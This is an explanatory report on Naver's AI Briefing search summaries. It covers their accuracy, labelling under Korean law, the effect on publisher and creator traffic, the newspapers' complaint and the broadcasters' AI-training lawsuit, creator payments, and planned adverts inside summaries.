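Naver does not appear to have published an error rate for AI Briefing. No independent audit has turned up in the international research literature, though one may exist in Korean. Researchers have examined other companies' services, for example in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026). The broadcasters' study found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, but Naver was not among the four assistants it covered (DW, *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals*, 2025). Its questions were also all about current affairs,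 while AI Briefing handles many questions whose answers rarely change.

*Information amount, accuracy, and relevance of generative artificial intelligence platforms' answers* independently tested six AI platforms in December 2023, including Naver's chatbot Clova X. It compared their answers in English and Korean on seven learning objectives from a medical course about insects and other arthropods. Because it tested a chatbot, the results are limited evidence of how reliable Naver's search summaries are.

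A small audit could be useful. If graders checked 1,000 summaries from a random sample of real searches and found errors in 50, the true error rate would probably be about 4% to 6%. Naver could do this most easily because it has records of what people search for. Outside researchers would have to write their own list of questions, which works well for a single subject. *Answer Bubbles* cites one such study of baby care and pregnancy, in which Google's AI Overviews and its snippets disagreed on 33% of queries and rarely included medical safeguards.

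An audit of AI Briefing would be most valuable for health questions. At an event on 2 December 2026, an industry body, the Korea Association for ICT Promotion, discussed reports from the public about risky AI answers. 박 (2026), in *해열제 복용법 틀리고 추가 노출 권하고...생성형AI 위험제보 376건*, counts 376 reports and describes wrong advice on fever medicine and first aid for a sick child. The reports concern generative AI in general, so they don't show how many errors Naver made. But parents ask search engines the same questions, and a summary of an approved hospital's page could still give the dose for the wrong age.

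### Corrections and labels

The Dokdo case shows that Naver can correct a summary quickly once an error becomes public. People who read the earlier version may never learn of the error, because the corrected summary replaces the old one. It is less clear how easily an ordinary user can report a mistake from within AI Briefing, or what warning, if any, Naver shows beside the text.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI services to tell users in advance that a service uses AI and to mark its output as AI-generated. Both duties very probably apply to AI Briefing, since Naver offers its AI-written summaries to the public. The product's name already gives users some notice that it uses AI.

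The date of the press release, printed next to the link, would have been much more useful to the person who searched for short selling than a label of this kind. The label would not have helped, because they could already see that the answer came from AI Briefing.

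## What the summaries mean for publishers, creators and traffic

The links in AI Briefing may bring visitors to the source pages, but the summary can also remove the reason to visit. Suppose 100 people search for how to remove a wine stain, and ten pages get ten visits each. Naver then adds a summary that draws on one of these pages and links to it. If only 60 people still open a page, and 20 of them choose the linked one, that page's visits double, while the other nine pages' combined visits fall from 90 to 40. The owner of the linked page may be pleased with AI Briefing even though total visits have fallen by 40%.

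The balance also depends on the question. Someone who wanted a date or a phone number has little reason to click once a summary gives it, but someone choosing a hotel probably still wants to see the rooms.

### News inside Naver

AI Briefing uses news articles. A reporter who tested it in its first week found large news outlets among the sources it linked to. The terms on which Naver uses the articles are less clear.

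Naver has two main kinds of agreement with news outlets. It carries content partners' full articles on its own news pages, while its search results link to search partners' sites. An AI summary could therefore reduce visits to a search partner's site, while a content partner would mostly lose readers on Naver. Estimating the damage to publishers' sites requires knowing what share of their news Koreans already read on Naver's pages, which Naver does not appear to publish.

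New outlets find it very hard to get either kind of agreement. *네이버, 뉴스 제휴 심사 607개사 신청⋯최종 통과 매체는 0곳* (정, 2026) reports that 607 outlets applied in 2026, 148 for content partnerships and 459 for search partnerships. Of these, 243 passed a first, numerical assessment. Outside experts then spent 14 weeks judging their quality and admitted none. The committee in charge is considering lower pass marks for the next round. An outlet that already has an agreement has good reason to accept Naver's terms, since it might not get back in if it left.

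### The newspapers' complaint

On 24 April 2025, the Korea Newspaper Association announced that it had filed a complaint against Naver with the Korea Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Newspaper Association Files Complaint with Fair Trade Commission Against Naver*, the association made three accusations:

- Naver trained HyperCLOVA and HyperCLOVA X on news without explicit consent or proper payment.
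- Naver did not disclose which articles it had used, or how many, so outlets could not exercise their rights.
- Naver copied, summarised and reorganised news in Cue: and AI Briefing without permission, which gave readers less reason to visit news sites and cost the outlets revenue.

The association added that the answers often distorted the original context or left out important information, and that some cited no clear source or an unrelated article. It gave no count of such answers in its announcement. Neither of AI Briefing's two well-documented errors involved a news article.

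The association accused Naver of abusing its dominance in search and online news distribution, and the bargaining power that its partnership agreements give it. It wanted Naver to stop the practices, disclose its training data and set fair standards for payment. The Asia Business Daily's *Newspaper Association's First Sanction on 'AI News Learning'* reports that the association also planned to ask for a change in the law to require disclosure of training sources, and to file similar complaints against foreign companies such as OpenAI and Google.

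Using news articles to train a model and using them to answer searches raise different issues. A search answer can draw on an article published that day, while the articles used in training may be years old. Even a model that had never trained on news could summarise that day's front page and take readers away from it.

Naver's reply dealt mainly with training. According to news coverage gathered in the OECD's *Naver Faces Investigation for Unauthorized AI News Data Usage*, Naver said that it does not use news without consent. In October 2025 Kim Gwanghyun, who heads Naver's search and data platform division, was asked in parliament whether HyperCLOVA had trained on the main broadcasters' news. Kim said that Naver had changed its terms in May 2023 and had not used data without media outlets' consent since then, The Asia Business Daily reported. This leaves open what Naver did before May 2023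 and doesn't address the accusation that AI Briefing takes readers from news sites.

The commission does not appear to have announced a decision on the complaint by early December 2026. According to MLex (2026), it has been surveying 29 developers of AI services and 17 companies that build AI into their products as part of a study of the wider market, and a policy report is due by the end of the year. The survey covers unfair trade practices, so the report may address the newspapers' concerns, but it would not decide their case.

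### The broadcasters' lawsuit

South Korea's three main terrestrial broadcasters, KBS, MBC and SBS, sued Naver in January 2025, accusing it of training HyperCLOVA and HyperCLOVA X on their news without permission, in breach of copyright and unfair competition law. The Asia Business Daily's *The Inevitable Has Happened* reports that they want damages and a ban on such training. *Broadcasters sue Naver for copyright violations* (Lee, 2025) reports that before suing, they asked Naver where its training data came from, and Naver refused to tell them.

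The case depends largely on what the broadcasters agreed to. At a hearing in August 2026, Naver said it had told them in 2018 and 2020 that it planned to use their news to develop AI models. The broadcasters deny that they were adequately informed, since today's generative AI appeared only years after their agreements with Naver (Yoo, 2026, *Naver's pre-ChatGPT AI disclosures disputed in South Korean copyright trial*). Naver also maintains that its contracts allowed the training (MLex, *Naver maintains contracts shield it from broadcasters' AI copyright claims*). The broadcasters may well have accepted "AI development" when it meant better article recommendations, and the court will have to decide whether that consent extends to a model that writes its own answers.

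Naver's second defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. The court also heard arguments on whether the news reports qualify for copyright, because Korean law does not protect reports that merely convey facts. The Korea Newspaper Association wants parliament to delete that exemption.

The arguments ended on 1 December 2026, and the court will rule on 4 February 2027. *지상파 3사·네이버 'AI 무단학습' 소송 내년 2월 선고* (이, 2026) describes this as the first Korean ruling on whether a large technology company may train AI on a news organisation's work. The broadcasters put their damages at 41.0 to 47.7 billion won, based on what their news costs to produce and on a 2025 study of how to price news for AI. Production cost is a debatable basis because it measures what the broadcasters spent, which may be far from what they lost or what Naver gained.

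A win for the broadcasters would not by itself stop AI Briefing from summarising their articles. The court's reasoning could still matter for search answers, because the broadcasters' lawyer asked the judges to consider the whole process from developing a model to generating content.

### Paying for news

Kim told parliament that Naver gives some companies, such as Brilliant Company, AI technology in exchange for content. But an official at one of the broadcasters said in December 2026 that there were no talks on compensation for AI training, according to 이.

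At a parliamentary seminar in July 2026, Kim Kyung-tae of the Korea Artificial Intelligence Association suggested that Korean outlets bargain together through a news suppliers' association, led by public media, that would also track how AI companies use articles. *"AI에 뉴스 주권 빼앗길라"…언론 연대해 '뉴스공급자협회' 설립 제안* (서, 2026) reports that the association would charge separately for training, citation, display and reworking. Separate prices would suit outlets that object to some uses more than others, such as a paper willing to sell its archive for training but not to let a search engine summarise today's exclusive.

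Google has started a trial in which it pays about 100 publishers whose content contributes to its AI answers, according to Jason Lee's *구글 AI 검색이 답을 주면, 언론은 무엇으로 사나* (2026). One early participant gets more than $1 million a year, while several small sites got less than $1,000 over several months. Google keeps the formula secret, and turning down the money does not keep a publisher's content out of the answers. Edaily's *"기사 공짜로 못 쓴다"…구글, CNN 등 400개 언론사에 돈 준다* (2026) reports that Google is also paying outlets such as CNN and the Financial Times as it develops an AI news service, and that more than 400 outlets worldwide supply content.

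유 reported that from 7 September 2026, Naver's terms would bar developers from feeding search results obtained through its data interface into AI, or using them to train or evaluate AI. Publishers want similar control over their articles.

### What Naver's engagement figures measure

In June 2025, NAVER released several figures as signs that users liked AI Briefing. None of them measures visits to outside sites.

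| Naver's figure | Compared with | What could produce it without outside visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Click-through rate 8 percentage points higher | Older answer boxes | Clicks that lead to Naver's own blogs and forums |
| 22% more time in the top search area | The time of AI Briefing's launch | People reading the summary there |
| 3.4 times as many clicks on related questions | The earlier keyword suggestions | Further searches on Naver |
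| 50% more clicks on "See More" | Not stated | People opening a longer summary |

The click-through rate is the most relevant figure for publishers, because some of the clicks may go to sources, but Naver gave only the difference between the two rates. An increase from 2% to 10% would be much more dramatic than one from 40% to 48%. An answer box is also a weak comparison, because it is meant to answer the question without a click. AI Briefing could have a higher click-through rate than an answer box and still send fewer people to other sites than a plain list of links would.

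More time spent at the top of the results page could even hurt publishers, if it replaces time people used to spend on news sites or blogs.

In November 2025, Choi said that clicks on related questions had risen more than fivefold since April, according to The Asia Business Daily. Wider coverage could explain most of the increase, and these clicks keep people on Naver.

Naver could measure how AI Briefing affects clicks to outside sites by hiding it from a random group of users for a few weeks and comparing their clicks per search with everyone else's.

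### How much traffic could sites lose?

A hypothetical example shows how the size of the loss depends on coverage. Suppose summaries appear on 20% of searches and cut outbound clicks on those searches by 40%. The 20% is close to Naver's latest coverage figure, but the 40% is invented. If all searches led to equally many clicks beforehand, the total loss is:

0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, or 8%

If coverage doubled to 40%, as Naver plans, the loss would double to 16%.

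The estimated loss depends heavily on the assumption of equal clicks. Searches with a simple answer probably led to fewer clicks than other searches even before AI Briefing. If they led to half as many, they accounted for 11% of all clicks, and the total loss would be about 4.4%. If they led to twice as many, they accounted for a third of all clicks, and the loss would be about 13%.

Losses at individual sites can also differ widely from the average. In the same example, a site that gets all its search visitors from questions with summaries could lose 40% of them, while a site whose subjects never trigger a summary would lose none. When Naver added health, finance and entertainment to AI Briefing in late 2025, it exposed sites covering those subjects to this risk.

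No independent figures have turned up on how AI Briefing has affected visits to Korean publishers or bloggers. InternetTrend's published figures give only each search engine's share, so they don't show this effect.

The best available comparisons come from Google. Jason Lee cites a June 2026 Reuters Institute report, which found that Google search referrals to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% worldwide and by 38% in the United States in the year from November 2024. AI summaries may not have caused all of the drop, because interest in news varies from year to year and some readers may have moved to chatbots or video.

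An experiment gives better evidence of cause. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University randomly divided 1,100 American Google users into groups. In the group that could search only through AI Mode, Google's conversational search, the click rate to outside sites fell by 18.8 percentage points. AI Mode resembles AI Tab more than AI Briefing, which leaves the ordinary results in place below the summary, so the result is more of a warning about AI Tab. Korean users may also behave differently.

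There is some evidence that readers click through from AI answers to the original articles. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 56% of Koreans who used AI chatbots for news said they did, the highest share of any country surveyed. But people often overstate how carefully they read, and the question was about chatbots rather than search summaries.

Summaries may also change which sites get the clicks that remain. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources in Google's AI Overviews with Google's ordinary results for 11,500 queries in December 2025, but did not measure clicks. On average, only 18% of the pages in either list were in both. AI Overviews were more likely to use Google-owned sites and less likely to use popular, government or university sites.

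Naver has an even stronger reason to favour its own sites, since so much Korean writing is on its blogs and forums. A similar comparison of AI Briefing's sources with Naver's ordinary search results would show whether Naver does so.

Grossman and colleagues also found that sites which blocked Google's AI crawler (the program that collects pages for AI use) appeared less often in AI Overviews, even though Google could still access their content for the summaries. A publisher that blocks AI may lose its links in the summaries without regaining its former readers. Korean outlets would face the same choice if Naver let them opt out of AI Briefing while staying in search.

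### Naver's support for creators

In June 2025, Naver announced plans for an "AI Highlight Project" to help creators benefit from AI search. It said it might put badges on posts that AI Briefing cited, and that it was working on a display that would let readers join a forum, follow a blogger or subscribe to paid content. These features could help creators turn people looking for a single fact into regular readers.

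It is unclear how much of this Naver built under that name. By mid-2026 it was running Naver Mate, a payment scheme with a similar aim. 정 (2026), in *"AI 시대, 창작자에 직접 보상이 합리적"⋯학계서 주목한 네이버 창작자 지원*, reports that Naver picks about 3,000 creators a month, partly by how often AI Briefing cites them. Each gets a basic 300,000 won a month, and the best get more. The basic payments total 10.8 billion won a year, just over half of the scheme's annual budget of about 20 billion won.

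Naver Mate pays creators for being useful to AI Briefing, whether or not anyone visits their pages. This partly addresses the problem the newspapers raised, but only for creators Naver selects. Others whose posts appear in the summaries get a link but no payment from the scheme. The scheme also shows that Naver can count citations by creator. It could presumably count them by news outlet too, which would give Naver and the newspapers a starting point for setting a price.

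*네이버 메이트, AI 브리핑 인용 48% 늘었다…AI 검색·창작자 선순환 강화* (변, 2026) reports that AI Briefing's cumulative citations of Naver Mate creators rose by more than 48% in a month, and treats this as a sign that the scheme is working. But a cumulative total grows even if the monthly number of citations stays the same. In that case, it would rise by 50% between the second month and the third. Even an increase in monthly citations would not show that more people had visited the creators' pages.

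In October 2026, Jung Yoon-hyuk of Korea University surveyed 100 creators and 200 users, and both groups preferred paying individual creators to paying platforms or a common fund. About 77% of the users said that AI summaries could not fully replace human experience and expertise, and 95.5% said it was important to check what an AI answer was based on. But people don't always do what they say is important, so the second figure may not mean more visits for sites that depend on source links.

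### Adverts in AI Briefing and AI Tab

Naver began testing adverts in AI Briefing in early May 2026 and told advertisers that general users would see them from 21 July. According to 정, the adverts would appear as text answers, chosen to fit both the summary and what the user was looking for. Naver was expected to label them and to restrict medical advertising. No later report confirming that the adverts started on that date has been found.

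Choi had told investors the previous November that Naver wanted adverts and content to be "seamlessly integrated" within answers. This is risky in a service that people use to find facts, because the more smoothly an advert fits into a summary, the more likely readers are to miss the label and take it for part of the answer. Someone who asks how to treat damp in a bathroom should be able to tell a housing agency's advice from a dehumidifier company's advert.

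Adverts in summaries also give Naver a stronger reason to keep people on its results page. A reader who doesn't click through may still see an advert that earns Naver money, while the site that supplied the information loses the chance to show its own.

In July 2026, the month the AI Briefing adverts were due, Naver said it had no plans to put adverts in AI Tab because reliable answers and users' trust mattered more. The same concern applies to AI Briefing, which reaches far more people. Naver may think the risk is smaller there because people are used to adverts among search results, whereas in a conversation they may expect advice. AI Tab can also make money without adverts by leading users to Naver's shops and booking services.

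Naver's promise about AI Tab covered only its plans at the time. Lee reported that, at the same technology briefing, the company also said the costs of rising use and the way it runs the service would require business decisions later.
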